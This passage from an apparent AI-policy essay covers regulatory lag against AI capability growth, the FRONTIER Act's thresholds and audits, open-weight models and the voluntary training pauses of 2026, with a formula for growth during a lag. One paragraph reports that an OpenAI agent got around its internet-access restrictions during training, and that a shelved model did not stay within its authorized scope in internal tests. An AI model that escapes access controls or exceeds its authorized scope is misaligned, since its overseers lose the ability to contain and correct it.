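Progress could also become faster than the formula assumes. METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic estimated that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives their range as 1.3 to 3 times and says they attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If the whole industry's doubling time fell from 120 to 60 days, the growth factor over 512 days would rise from 19 to about 370.

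That would be a lot to infer from one company's results. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors, and cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

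### A rule does not have to name a model

The June order against Fable 5 named two models, and an airworthiness directive names a type of aircraft, but most of the lasting rules in the earlier cases were not tied to specific products. The Drug Amendments of 1962 still govern drugs invented after Kennedy signed them, and OSHA's standard applies to new chemical plants as well as those standing in 1992. The best answer to the pacing argument is that the FRONTIER Act would likewise place its duties on developers, so replacing a model would not end them.

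The technical details of such a law can still become outdated. For example, as developers learn to use computing power more efficiently, they can build an equally capable model below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing shared safety standards on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but notes that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of a model's development, and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's own scores barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while the models' time horizon, as measured by METR, rose from about four minutes to about six hours.

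In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed instead that governments adopt requirements in advance that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities. This would remove most of the delay after a disaster, but it needs a measure of AI capabilities that both companies and regulators trust. METR's recent difficulties suggest that no such measure exists yet.

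Inspections would also have to keep up with releases. If a company released a flagship every 75 days, an annual audit like the one in the FRONTIER Act would happen about once for every five models. Brief testing of each model is possible. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release in September and tested it on five tasks. Anthropic chose to allow that access, and no federal law required it.

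Duties on developers are least useful against open-weight models. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. If that gap held, a law that took 512 days would arrive about a year after people could download a model as capable as the one that caused the disaster. This fits Collingridge's dilemma much better than the replacement of old models does, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

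### Companies did slow down in 2026

The formulas don't account for partial pauses in development during a crisis, such as those after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

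In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

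These decisions had a limited effect on releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing its August pause. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved model, the next flagship reached the public two and a half to seven weeks later than planned.

A pause can be added to the growth formula by subtracting its length, p, from the lag:

```
growth during the lag  =  2^((L − p) / d)
```

With a 120-day doubling time, a complete two-week halt across the industry would reduce the growth factor by about 8 percent, regardless of the lag's length. Canceling the growth during a lag like the 512 days after the Exxon Valdez spill would require every leading developer to stop for most of that time. A company that stopped alone could expect to lose the lead within weeks. Under a voluntary pause, it could also start again whenever it chose, which Boeing could not do during the 737 MAX grounding.
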